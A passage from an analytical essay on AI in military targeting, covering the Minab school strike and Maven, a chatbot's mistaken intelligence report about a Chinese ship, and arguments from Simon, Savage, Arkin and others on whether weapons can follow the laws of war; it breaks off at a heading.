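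Officials told Bloomberg of a series of missed opportunities rather than one catastrophic decision. The administration wanted an overwhelming assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left little time to finalise the target list. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for limiting civilian harm, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine, and included mapping the civilians and civilian buildings around a target. According to the Los Angeles Times, it is unclear whether a review would have raised questions about the school.

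The officials also blamed excessive reliance on AI. Central Command was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and command software, which combines more than 150 data inputs into one picture for commanders. The school site entered Maven with its old classification and later became one of the recommended targets for the first day. In past conflicts, staffs had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but much of that work took several minutes with Maven. Some personnel expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent information, although it is not clear why they expected this. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

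Nobody has shown that an AI system chose the school independently, as the New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out. It cites Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, as saying that humans kept final authority over what to attack. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that elsewhere in the campaign, tools such as Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders.

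*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who rejected the focus on AI from the start. The investigators' account is compatible with that view, since it is people who rely too heavily on software. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, also holds commanders responsible. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that he sees no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence. He added that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work.

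Satellite images, a public website and an analyst's note all indicated that the target at Minab was a school, but the people who approved it did not consult them. In September, United Nations investigators found that American forces had not met the legal requirement to take every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target. They said the failure went beyond negligence and that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime.

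This makes Minab a weaker example for critics of autonomous weapons than it first appears. Step 3 of their argument is that designers cannot foresee every situation, but here the targeting systems already carried warnings about the weakness that led to the strike. The case gives mixed support to step 5, that a person would have caught the omission. An analyst noticed the change in 2019, but others later approved the target without learning of it.

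### The report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report that circulated across the American military falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The claim came from a chatbot, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported for CNN in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

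According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command had intelligence from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest, and asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

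Commanders treated the report like any other. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely. They discovered that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had got the cargo wrong, and called off the operation. One source told CNN that the report had "almost started a war". A boarding might have led only to a diplomatic row, but it would still have been a serious step to take because of a chatbot's mistake.

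The chatbot derived a new input from real ones and got it wrong. This error does not fit any of the four gaps, because no enemy planted it and it did not come from a missing or outdated record. Developers call this kind of invention a hallucination, and it was well known long before 2026. Combining more sources does not prevent it and may make the result more convincing, because a reader who learns that a conclusion draws on classified intercepts may assume the intercepts support it.

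Commanders did not know what the ship was actually carrying, or that the identification of its cargo came from a chatbot. CNN could not determine what the cargo was, but officials established that the chatbot was wrong, so better evidence was presumably within reach and the analyst had not checked it. The analyst knew that a chatbot had made the identification, but the summary of the findings in the standard format left this out. A single line stating that a chatbot had inferred the cargo from reporting about a manifest would have shown commanders which claim to check first.

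People caught the error, which supports step 5 better than anything at Minab does, but they caught it late and only after another person had let it through. Nobody outside the military can tell how often such checks succeed. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before and the services have no joint guidelines for catching them. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* adds that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards. An uncaught error may also never make the news, or may make it without anyone tracing it to a chatbot.

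### The case for more sensors and more checking

Minab can also be used to argue for more automation. Analysts did not finish reviewing the records before the war, but software can compare a label with each new satellite image as it arrives. The fence at Minab had been visible for about ten years.

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that review the underlying intelligence again, look for anything that would disqualify a target, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the software had already caught some anomalies. This is encouraging, but it comes from one unnamed person, who didn't say how many anomalies the software caught, how many errors it missed, or how many false alarms it raised. The military could get those numbers by planting known errors in a copy of a target list and comparing how many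 the software and a human staff each find.

Using several kinds of sensor helps because they fail in different circumstances. Radar works through cloud that blocks a camera, and a thermal camera can pick out people in the dark. If three sensors each miss 1 in 10 groups of civilians near a target, and their misses are independent, all three miss only 1 group in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Deception also becomes harder, because a decoy tank has to look right, give off heat and reflect radar like a real one.

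The benefit shrinks quickly if the sensors can fail together. Suppose that in 5 cases out of 100 the civilians are in a cellar, where none of the three sensors can detect them. The combined miss rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1 per cent, roughly fifty times the earlier figure. A fourth sensor that cannot detect people in cellars would hardly lower that rate. Databases can also share an error. If five databases copied a classification from one old record, their agreement provides no more evidence than that record alone.

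The number of feeds matters less than whether one of them carries the missing fact. Maven already combined more than 150 inputs when the school was entered as a military site. Connecting Maven to the tool that held the analyst's note might have saved the children.

Warnings also have to be specific enough for people to act on them. Suppose 600 of 1,000 target records are more than ten years old, and 10 of those 600 describe sites that are no longer military. A warning based on age flags all 600, so only 1 warning in 60 identifies a real mistake, and commanders in a hurry may start to ignore them. If software instead compares the records with recent images, finds 8 of the 10 mistakes and raises 40 false alarms, staff have 48 files to examine, and 1 in 6 contains a real mistake. This check misses two sites that the age warning would have flagged, but it may still save more people, because a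 staff can read 48 files in a day. Before Minab, commanders set aside warnings about the age of the records, but a warning that recent images showed a playground would have been much harder to dismiss.

### When nobody had the fact

A machine may lack a fact that someone on its own side has, or that someone could have found in time. It may then help to connect the machine to the person or file that has the fact, or to let someone who knows it make the decision. If nobody had the fact or could have found it, replacing the machine with a person would not supply it, although a more cautious person might still hold fire.

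Critics who rely on step 5 need cases in which the person replacing the software would have had information that the software lacked. It is not enough that someone else had it. Parents in Minab knew that the building was a school, and a soldier at its gate would have known within seconds. But the person who might have replaced the software would probably have been working at a desk far from Iran, using the same database.

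A day later, on 1 March, an Iranian drone hit a command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six US Army Reserve soldiers. This strike comes closer to a case in which nobody had the relevant fact. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, which draws on a heavily redacted Army report, states that the drone went undetected. Software connected to the same sensors would presumably not have detected it either. The Army's investigators concluded that "[e]very effort was made to prevent injury and loss of life".

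Some of the soldiers disagree. They told CBS that before the war they had seen American intelligence that put the post on an Iranian target list, and a major who survived the attack has complained to Congress that senior officials ignored warnings and failed to plan for drones. Although nobody at the post knew that this drone was coming, people knew that one might, which would have been reason enough to fortify the post or move the soldiers elsewhere.

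Designers can often supply a general fact of this kind in advance, even when no sensor could supply the particular fact. Without knowing anything about Minab, they could write a rule that software must treat any target record older than five years as unconfirmed and hold back the strike until someone has checked it. The rule would probably have kept the school off the first day's list, but also many real military sites that the commanders wanted to hit before Iran could respond.

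## Bounded rationality and limited time

Checking old target records before an attack takes time, and delay can also kill people. Every decision-maker, human or machine, has to stop checking at some point and act. So a demand that a weapon take account of everything relevant may be impossible to meet. The economist Herbert Simon developed the standard theory of how to decide reasonably under such limits, which he called bounded rationality.

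### Good enough instead of best

Traditional economics assumed a decision-maker who knows the available options, can value every outcome and can work out which option is best. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) sets out what this requires. In one version, the decision-maker needs a value V(s) for each outcome s, and a probability P(s) that a given action will lead to it. The best action is the one with the highest expected value, the sum of V(s) × P(s) over all outcomes. Nobody can compute that sum without first listing the outcomes, so the method cannot account for what Simon called "unanticipated consequences". He wrote that there was no evidence that people facing complex choices make such calculations, or that they could.

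Simon proposed a less demanding alternative, which he called satisficing in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978). The decision-maker sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, examines options one at a time, and takes the first whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. Someone selling a house, for example, can accept the first offer above a certain price. To calculate the ideal price, the seller would need the probabilities of all future offers. Simon thought that real sellers instead start with a high price, see what buyers offer, and adjust it.

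Bounded rationality limits how much a system can weigh in the time it has, whereas the frame problem is the difficulty of finding what is relevant in the first place. In chess, everything relevant is on the board, but Simon estimated that eight moves by each side in the middle of a game could go about 10^24 ways. A computer that checked a billion of these every second would need more than 30 million years. When Simon looked for a clearly good move instead of the best one, he cut the number to fewer than 100 in each of the two positions he tried. Dennett's first robot, which illustrates the frame problem, needed only one more deduction, and making it would have taken almost no time.

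Simon applied these limits to both "men and computers". Chess programs now beat every human player, but they examine only a tiny fraction of the possible games. If they cannot consider every possibility even in chess, no commander or weapon will do so in a war.

*Herbert Simon's satisficing life* (2011), an essay on Simon's autobiography, raises a doubt about applying this reasoning to war. Gathering more information can take more time and effort than a decision is worth, which is obvious when someone is choosing a restaurant. The essay suggests that the same argument may be "flatly unpersuasive" when lives depend on the outcome. High stakes are a reason to search longer and to set a higher standard for what is good enough. But a crew with a missile 40 seconds away has to stop searching within 40 seconds, even though lives are at stake.

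A more serious worry is that the standard of evidence can fall. Simon noted that people expect more when good options are easy to find and settle for less when good options are scarce. That is sensible when selling a house, but a staff that needs 1,000 targets by morning and has confirmed only 600 may start accepting weaker evidence for the rest. Software with a fixed threshold would apply the same threshold to every target unless someone changed it.

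### What a second look is worth

With the right numbers, a decision-maker can calculate when to stop looking for more information. In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), the statistician Leonard Savage gives the example of a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and is unsure about the sixth. If the sixth is rotten, breaking it straight into the bowl ruins the other five. Breaking it into a saucer first protects them but leaves a saucer to wash.

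The value of information is how much a further observation would improve the expected result. For example, a cook who is unsure whether an egg is good should break it into a saucer first if the value of checking is greater than the trouble of washing the saucer.

In an invented military example, a ship's crew has detected an unidentified contact and thinks that it is hostile with probability 0.8. The possible results have these scores:

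| | Contact is hostile | Contact is not hostile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engage | +10 | −100 |
| Hold fire | −20 | 0 |

Engaging now has an expected score of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = −12. Holding fire has an expected score of 0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × 0 = −16. Without more information, the crew should engage.

Now suppose that the crew can take a second look with a camera that is right 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the contact is hostile. Out of 100 such contacts, 80 are hostile and 20 are not. Using the camera, the crew correctly identifies 72 of the hostile contacts and mistakes 2 of the others for hostile. Engaging these 74 scores 72 × 10 − 2 × 100 = 520. Holding fire on the other 26, of which 8 are hostile, scores 8 × (−20) = −160. The total is 360, or 3.6 per contact, compared with −12 without the second look, a gain of 15.6. If each minute of delay takes 3 off the score for a contact,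 the second look improves the result only if it takes less than 5.2 minutes.

Sometimes another look cannot improve the decision. If the crew were already 99 per cent sure that the contact was hostile, a camera report to the contrary would reduce that only to about 92 per cent. With these scores, engaging is the better choice whenever the probability is above about 77 per cent, so the crew would engage whatever the camera reported, and waiting for the report would only delay the decision.

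These answers depend on numbers that a crew may not have. If the camera were right only 70 per cent of the time, the look would be worth 6.8 and would be justified only if it took less than about 2.3 minutes. A crew that overestimated its camera's accuracy could wait too long. Simon made this objection to calculating the ideal amount of search, because people generally don't know how much time and effort further search will take or what it will bring. Satisficing avoids the problem because it needs only a standard for what is good enough, although someone still has to set that standard.

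In the example, a second look that takes six minutes by hand isn't worth taking, but it becomes worthwhile if software can do it in one. AI should therefore lead to more checking, if commanders spend the saved time that way. Galetta, De Simone and Franco (2026), in *The Impact of AI on Decision-Making in High-Stakes Environments*, reviewed 388 academic, military and institutional sources and concluded that speed tends to take priority over precision. They describe people moving from deliberating themselves to validating options that a machine has generated. Their review, published in a management journal, summarizes what other writers report and does not measure how commanders use their time, but it is consistent with what officials said about the use of Maven on the first day of the Iran war.

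### Small worlds and large worlds

The crew's calculation leaves out anything that isn't in the table. Suppose civilians are beside 5 in every 100 hostile contacts, and attacking one of those 5 scores −300 instead of +10. The true expected score for engaging at once is then −24.4, while holding fire still scores −16, so the crew should hold fire. They would not discover this by doing the same sums more carefully or on a faster computer. The second look might not help either, because the camera operator is checking whether the contact is hostile and may not be looking for civilians.

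Savage had a remedy for doubts people know they have. A cook who isn't sure whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette can split each possibility in two, so the table has four columns instead of two. The crew could likewise add columns for cases where civilians are near a contact, but only if someone had thought of that possibility.

Savage compared the proverbs "look before you leap" and "cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its limit, the first would require a person to choose now, in every detail, a policy for the rest of their life that covers everything that might happen. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and thought that people could not even plan a picnic that way. They have to leave some decisions until later. In practice they confine their attention to what he called a small world, a problem cut down until they can consider everything in it beforehand. The economist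 Ken Binmore, in *Making decisions in large worlds*, describes a large world as one where you cannot cross some bridges before you come to them.

*Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* contrasts two engineering problems. A manufacturer who wants to make a soup can with as little tin as possible can use geometry to find a provably best design. Someone designing an aircraft's flight control system cannot prove that a design is best, because the operating conditions are too complex and uncertain.

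An operational design domain, such as a closed stretch of sea where a weapon may fire only at fast, low-flying objects, is meant to give the weapon a small world. But Savage could not give a general rule for choosing a small world. He thought the choice might be a matter of judgment and experience, though he added that people get a lot of practice at it and mostly agree. So even if the calculation inside the domain is exact, choosing the domain depends on the same kind of judgment that critics want to reserve for humans.

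Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, points out that Savage's theory requires a person's choices to be consistent with one another but does not make their beliefs accurate. A weapon could follow the theory perfectly with a badly wrong estimate of how many contacts are hostile. Binmore also argues that someone who meets an event they had not thought through would be foolish not to think again, and may reasonably reach a conclusion that their original model did not provide for. An officer who spots a lifeboat beside a contact can think again, but a weapon can do so only if its software can detect that something is outside its model. Designers would then have to decide whether the weapon should reconsider, hold fire or call for help.

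Designers can partly allow for what they have missed by subtracting a safety margin from the score for engaging. In the original example, a margin of more than 4 would make the crew hold fire instead of engaging at once. Nobody can calculate the right margin from the table, but a navy with good records of past surprises could estimate it.

Simon described two ways to cope when a problem is too big to solve. One is to find the best solution to a simplified problem, and the other is to find a satisfactory solution to a more realistic one. The crew's table is an example of the first. An officer who works through a checklist of twenty warning signs without assigning them probabilities is doing the second. Simon thought neither approach was better in general.

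### When fewer inputs work better

*Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) examines heuristics, simple rules that ignore some of the available information, and reports that using less information, computation and time can improve accuracy. A later review, also titled *Homo Heuristicus* (Brighton and Gigerenzer, 2012), describes how a player can catch a ball by attending to a single variable, without working out where it will land. Dogs chasing a Frisbee do something similar by keeping it at a constant angle in their view.

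The statistical reason is that a rule with many inputs needs a lot of data. Suppose an army wants to know how often trucks on a road at night carry fighters. It has records of 40 trucks, but only 4 drove at night. The true rate is 30 per cent at night and 20 per cent overall. If an analyst uses only the 4 night records, her estimate will be right on average over many samples, but about one time in four (0.7^4) none of the 4 trucks will have carried fighters, and she will conclude that night traffic is harmless. If she ignores the time of day and uses all 40 records, her estimate will tend to be 10 percentage points too low, but chance will affect it much less.

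The average squared error of an estimate is the square of its bias (how far off it is on average) plus its variance (how much it changes from sample to sample). For the analyst who ignores the time of day, this is 0.1² + (0.2 × 0.8)/40 = 0.014, a typical error of about 12 percentage points. For the analyst who uses only the night records, it is 0 + (0.3 × 0.7)/4 = 0.0525, or about 23 points. With ten times as many records of each kind, the typical errors would be about 10 and 7 points, and the more detailed method would be more accurate. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012) use this trade-off in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma* to challenge the common view that simple rules save effort at the expense of accuracy.

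So a weapon that uses few inputs isn't necessarily worse than one that uses many, especially early in a war, when there are few examples to learn from. But this argument is about average accuracy, which a rare consideration barely affects. If a protective emblem such as a red cross appears on 1 in every 1,000 vehicles, a rule that ignores emblems loses at most a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy, but a weapon following that rule may attack every ambulance it encounters. Designers don't need data to know that the emblem matters, because the law already requires attackers to respect it. They can have the emblem veto an attack and keep the rest of the rule simple.

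### Bounded autonomy

Jan Maarten Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy* (2024), applies Simon's idea to weapons, arguing that machines have only bounded autonomy just as people have only bounded rationality. He uses a definition from a 2018 paper by Kaber, under which a fully autonomous system would have to keep functioning in its environment, work without help and set its own goals. Schraagen thinks that any system's capacity to do this is very limited compared with the variety of real-world situations, so the system relies on a simplified model of its situation, as Simon's decision-makers do, and acts autonomously only with respect to that model.

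He then divides a weapon's autonomy into two parts. Platform autonomy is the weapon's ability to select and engage targets by itself. Mission autonomy is deciding what the weapon should do and within which constraints, which he assigns to people, often hundreds of them. One example is the close-in defence gun on ships, which engineers developed in the 1970s without AI. Operators set limits on the speed and angle of approach of the objects it may attack. The gun will also destroy a friendly aircraft within those limits, because its model has no category for friendly aircraft. Navies accept this omission because they use such guns only as a last resort.

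On this view, a weapon does not have to take everything relevant into account as long as the people who set its limits have done so well enough. Eggert, one of Schraagen's fellow contributors, replies that human control before a weapon is activated hardly shows that it needs none afterwards. Schraagen agrees but says that weapons with no human control after activation are rare. He named the Israeli Harpy, which attacks radars, and possibly Ukraine's Saker Scout drone as the only ones likely to be in use. If the investigators are right about the Molniya drones over Zaporizhzhia, that list is out of date. Schraagen also says that if a weapon picked targets in ways its programmers had not intended, testing should have revealed it. That is too optimistic, because testers can miss the same things as the designers.

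The analogy with Simon fails in one respect, because a house seller who gets no good offers can change the price, while a drone without a data link must keep the limits someone set before launch. Schraagen doesn't want weapons to revise their own goals, because commanders could not predict or trust weapons that did. This is a reasonable choice, but it rules out the rethinking that Binmore recommends when something unexpected happens. At most, the weapon can follow an earlier instruction to hold fire.

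Schraagen also argues that people planning an attack in advance are much less likely to make mistakes than an operator under time pressure, and gives the Tomahawk missile as an example. The missiles that hit the school in Minab were Tomahawks, and the mistake was in the planning. The strike shows that making a decision earlier helps only if people use the extra time to check it. It doesn't refute Schraagen's claim, because a single strike can't establish how often mistakes happen, and the planners of this one were also in a hurry.

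### Whose omissions are worse

Simon's theory undermines the argument against autonomous weapons to the extent that the argument requires considering everything relevant, since no soldier or staff could do that either. Critics can still argue that a machine's omissions are more serious than a person's. For example, a sentry might notice a white flag, while the software might have no way to represent surrender.

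Simon wrote in 1955 that if people and computers took a broad intelligence test, each would look like a genius on some parts where the other looked like a moron. If that holds for targeting, a machine and an officer will tend to miss different things, and each may catch some of the other's omissions, provided the officer has enough time to look.

Simon also noticed that people don't always accept the options they are given. He gave students and friends a problem in which an uncertain event could lead to either a very large profit or ruin. They were extremely reluctant to choose from the list and tried to invent safer alternatives. Similarly, a ship's officer choosing between engaging and holding fire might turn the ship away or radio the contact, and either could be better than both options in the table. Software that only compares those two options would never find the others, though a designer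 could add them and a language model might suggest them. Simon called his evidence "crude empiricism", and the people he asked were not under the time pressure of an approaching missile.

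## The limits of specification

A specification states, in rules, goals, examples or instructions, what a system is to do. Adding one missing option to a machine's software is usually easy. Providing for everything a designer can foresee is a much bigger job, and step 3 of the argument against autonomous weapons includes the claim that nobody can afford to finish it. Designers may leave out a situation they know about because they cannot describe it precisely enough, or because describing it would cost more than it seems worth. Situations that nobody has thought of are a separate problem, and a bigger drafting budget would not directly help with them.

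### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin's ethical governor is probably the fullest published attempt to write the laws of war into a machine. Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype with US Army funding and ran it in simulation in about 2009. They named it after the governor that kept James Watt's steam engine running within safe limits. When other software on an aircraft proposes an attack, the ethical governor allows or blocks it.

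The governor stores the laws and orders as constraints. Each constraint has a type (prohibition or obligation), an origin, a description in English, a switch that turns it on or off, and a logical condition. For example, the prohibition on attacks near cultural property applies when the software has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. One database holds the laws of war, and nobody can change it without two-key permission. Another holds the rules of engagement, the orders about when force is allowed on a particular mission.

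The governor turns sensor readings, mission data and outside intelligence into short statements, such as that the target is inside a permitted zone or near a hospital. It then applies a series of tests:

1. If the software has not identified the target with enough certainty, hold fire.
2. If any prohibition applies, hold fire.
3. If no obligation calls for an attack, hold fire.
4. Otherwise, look for the weapon and release point that would destroy the target with the least harm to others, and hold fire if that harm is still too great for the target's importance.

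For the last test, the governor takes the target's military necessity as given, on a scale from 1 to 5, and looks up how much collateral damage is acceptable. Arkin's team described the values as purely hypothetical:

| Military necessity | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

In one simulation, an aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a permitted zone. The governor blocked the attack because the soldiers were in a cemetery, which counted as a cultural landmark. In another, the aircraft found the convoy that Klincewicz discusses, with a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi nearby. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

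The governor holds fire unless a rule calls for an attack, so if its designers forget an obligation, the aircraft misses a target. Forgetting a prohibition is more serious because people may die. The designers can allow for such omissions by drafting the prohibitions broadly.

In his 2007 report on the design, Arkin called its first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision", as quoted in Bruce Schneier's blog post *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008). He later told the science writer Paul Hyman that he had received little or no feedback from the Pentagon and didn't know whether it would use the design. But he was confident about the logic, telling the robotics website Robohub that it did not have to be deep because the rules are so explicit in many cases.

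### What the conditions take for granted

Klincewicz objects that the explicit rules leave out the hardest part, which is working out the lethal consequences of an attack. When the governor has to do this, he writes, the software "performs a bit of magic". The prohibition on attacks near cultural property takes one line of logic, but it works only if other software has already established that the people are enemy soldiers, that the ground is a cemetery, and that a cemetery is a cultural landmark. Even the last of these is not obvious, because the prototype's description of cultural property lists historic monuments and buildings dedicated to religion, art, science or charity, but doesn't mention graves. Presumably someone in the laboratory decided that the cemetery should count, and someone also had to decide how many metres "close to" means.

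Arkin accepted much of this. Klincewicz notes that Arkin listed two abilities as unlikely in the near term: judging military necessity in the field and identifying targets accurately in the confusion of war. In the simulations, a person rated the necessity in advance as part of the mission, and the governor applied that rating. This may be a sensible division of labour, because a commander has more information about the campaign than an aircraft does, but the rating can go out of date during the flight.

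Image recognition has improved greatly since 2009, and trained software could now supply some of the information that the prototype assumed, such as whether a vehicle is a tank. But it could not learn from pictures of tanks how much destroying a particular one would matter to the campaign.

### Rules that differ, blur and interact

*LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2022) gives three reasons why following the laws of war is harder than it seems. Schieman, of the US Military Academy at West Point, does not think the difficulties are impossible to overcome, but he thinks people underestimate them because they follow rules so easily themselves.

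One difficulty is that rules differ in kind. An instruction such as "if the value is 1, write 0 and move the tape right" needs no interpretation, but "treat people with respect" applies to countless situations without naming a specific act. Rules can also require an act, such as white moving first in chess, or only permit it, such as castling. The governor has prohibitions and obligations but no category for an attack that a pilot may make or decline. The laws of war mostly leave that choice open, so a commander who wants the governor to attack convoys has to order what the law only permits. In the simulation, the order was that enemy convoys "must be engaged".

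Legal language is also vague. Article 57(4) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires forces at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. Schieman points out that the effect of the rule depends almost entirely on the word "reasonable", since a demanding reading makes it very restrictive and a lax one makes it very permissive. He compares this to telling his son "Don't hit people". That rule has exceptions, but adding "unless it is strictly necessary" only introduces another vague phrase.

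A designer might try to specify reasonable precautions in numbers, requiring the weapon to check the target again in the two minutes before firing and to wait up to ten minutes for passers-by to leave. Ten minutes is a short wait if the target is a parked truck, but far too long if it is a launcher about to fire at a city. A two-minute-old check may be fine in a desert but useless outside a school when lessons are about to end. The designer could replace the fixed limits with a calculation like the one for the ship's crew, so that the weapon keeps waiting as long as the expected saving in civilian lives outweighs the expected military loss. That rule adapts to each case, but it requires her to specify how much military loss to accept for each civilian life saved. The treaty does not supply that figure, and few governments would want to write one down.

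Requiring a written rate has some advantages. Outsiders could read and criticise it, which they cannot do with an officer's private sense of what is reasonable, and it would be the same for every commander. MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, goes much further and defends letting machines formulate, administer and enforce law, which by implication includes the law of war. But a uniform rate, if it were bad, would repeat the same mistake across a whole fleet.

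The last difficulty Schieman raises is that applying one rule can require reasoning about many others. The Hague Regulations of 1907 prohibit killing enemies "treacherously". The US Army's 1956 field manual interprets this as a ban on assassination and on putting a price on an enemy's head, which would be hard to infer from the prohibition alone. His other example concerns medical vehicles, which the Geneva Conventions protect if they display a red cross or red crescent. In counter-insurgency campaigns, rules of engagement have often let soldiers attack unmarked civilian vehicles that appeared to be giving medical care, because fighters used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. A soldier watching an unmarked van pick up a wounded man may need to consider the Conventions, their purpose, the local rules of engagement and the reason for those rules.

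The governor does not need this reasoning because any active prohibition blocks the attack. If its designers prohibited attacks on anyone giving medical care, it would not attack the van, and the enemy might get some rifles back. A state could accept that loss. So Schieman's problem is less serious for a weapon that its designers allow to be overcautious than for one that must both attack and hold fire when a good officer would.

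Proportionality is harder to specify because a simple veto cannot settle it. Arkin's table gives an answer for each of 20 combinations of necessity and harm. At necessity level 5 it allows "high" harm without an upper limit, so it treats 50 expected civilian deaths and 5,000 alike if both count as high. Designers could fix that with more categories, but rating military necessity is more difficult. Destroying a bridge may be very valuable if the enemy is about to retreat across it, but much less so if the enemy has two other bridges, and it may be a mistake if the attacker's own army needs the bridge next week.

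*The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki 2021) describes evaluating proportionality as a computational task at which machines are better than people, though Dombrovszki concedes that his claims about machines' abilities are speculative. The view is plausible for estimating the expected harm, since software can combine blast radii with population figures faster than any officer. It is less plausible for estimating the military advantage, or for judging how much harm a given advantage justifies. Human commanders have no formula for weighing harm against advantage either, and they often disagree about the answer.

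### Whether moral judgment fits into rules

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that a machine could exercise moral judgment only if someone could reduce that judgment to a complete list of principles, and that nobody can do this, even with better drafting. They draw on John McDowell, who held that however carefully someone drew up a moral code, there would be cases where applying it mechanically seemed wrong. They add that many philosophers who believed in general principles, including John Stuart Mill, thought people still need judgment to apply them.

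Checkpoints illustrate McDowell's point. A seemingly sensible order to fire at any car that doesn't stop would also apply to a frightened family who misread the signal. If an officer adds an exception for cars with children inside, attackers have a reason to bring children. The officer can add an exception to that exception, but it will have awkward cases of its own.

The argument depends on what it means to reduce judgment to rules. McDowell was writing about codes that a person could draw up and apply mechanically. A trained neural network also runs on a program, but nobody wrote moral principles into it, and it may not contain any that a person could read. Someone can therefore agree with McDowell and still think a trained machine could decide most cases as a good officer would. Purves and his colleagues doubted this because, following Hubert Dreyfus, they thought a computer's explicit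 instructions could never replicate people's tacit knowledge. Language models have since weakened that reason. They can usually tell a tactful letter from a rude one without having been given a complete set of rules for tact, although this doesn't show that they would judge well in combat.

Dombrovszki replies to critics of autonomous weapons by comparing the weapons with driverless cars. City traffic also has unwritten rules. A car has to understand a police officer's hand signals, allow for drivers who break the law, and perhaps exceed the speed limit slightly when everyone else does. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, although nobody has written a complete code of good driving. The comparison is weaker for telling fighters from civilians, because most road users want others to know what they are about to do, whereas guerrillas often want to look like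 civilians. Dombrovszki acknowledges that deception is common in war but claims that everyone has an interest in keeping fighters and civilians distinct, which is not true of a guerrilla without a uniform.

Bellaby (2021) argues in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* that autonomous weapons are not full ethical agents because their coding restricts them. He may be right, but a weapon could fall short of full agency and still hold fire when a good agent would. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser similarly accept that machines might make fewer mistakes about facts and in carrying out decisions. They present their objection as a strong reason against using the weapons, but one that other reasons could outweigh. So on their account, the limits of moral rules do not support a complete ban.

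### What a clause costs

Lawyers who draft contracts face a similar problem. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) starts from the economists' idea of a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that specifies what someone receives for every action in every possible state of the world. Real contracts specify far less. Even a simple promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten.

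Parties to a contract overlook some contingencies and deliberately leave others out. They may want to save the time and money it takes to think through a contingency and draft a term for it, they may expect that nobody could prove in court whether the condition had been met, or they may prefer to renegotiate when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that most of these reasons have counterparts in the design of AI systems, and they call mistakes in specifying a system's goals "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

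Cost alone can justify leaving out a contingency that everyone has foreseen. A clause that would completely prevent a loss is worth writing only if it costs less than the loss multiplied by the probability of the contingency. If the clause costs $50,000 and the loss would be $10 million, the probability must be above 0.5 per cent. If the clause would work only half the time, the threshold rises to 1 per cent.

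Providing for a rare contingency is more often worthwhile in software than in a contract, because a contract usually covers one deal, while engineers can copy a rule into every weapon of the same type. Suppose a contingency would cause a $10 million loss and arises on 1 mission in 100,000. The expected loss is $100 per mission, so a rule that costs $50,000 to write isn't worth it for a single flight. After 500 missions the expected loss equals the cost of the rule, and after 10,000 missions it is twenty times as much. A government that plans to use a weapon heavily can therefore justify spending money to provide for some very rare situations.

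The result also depends on who bears the loss. If an attack does $10 million of harm but the manufacturer expects to pay only $1 million of it, the manufacturer's threshold is 5 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent. It would save money by ignoring a contingency with a probability of 2 per cent, although the total expected harm is $200,000. The parties to a contract can at least bargain over its gaps, but civilians near a target have no part in negotiations between a defence ministry and its supplier. The law can require a clause whatever its price, as it does for the red cross emblem. A ministry with a fixed budget still has to choose which clauses to pay for, even though some people will reject any calculation that puts a dollar figure on a death.

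### A million combinations

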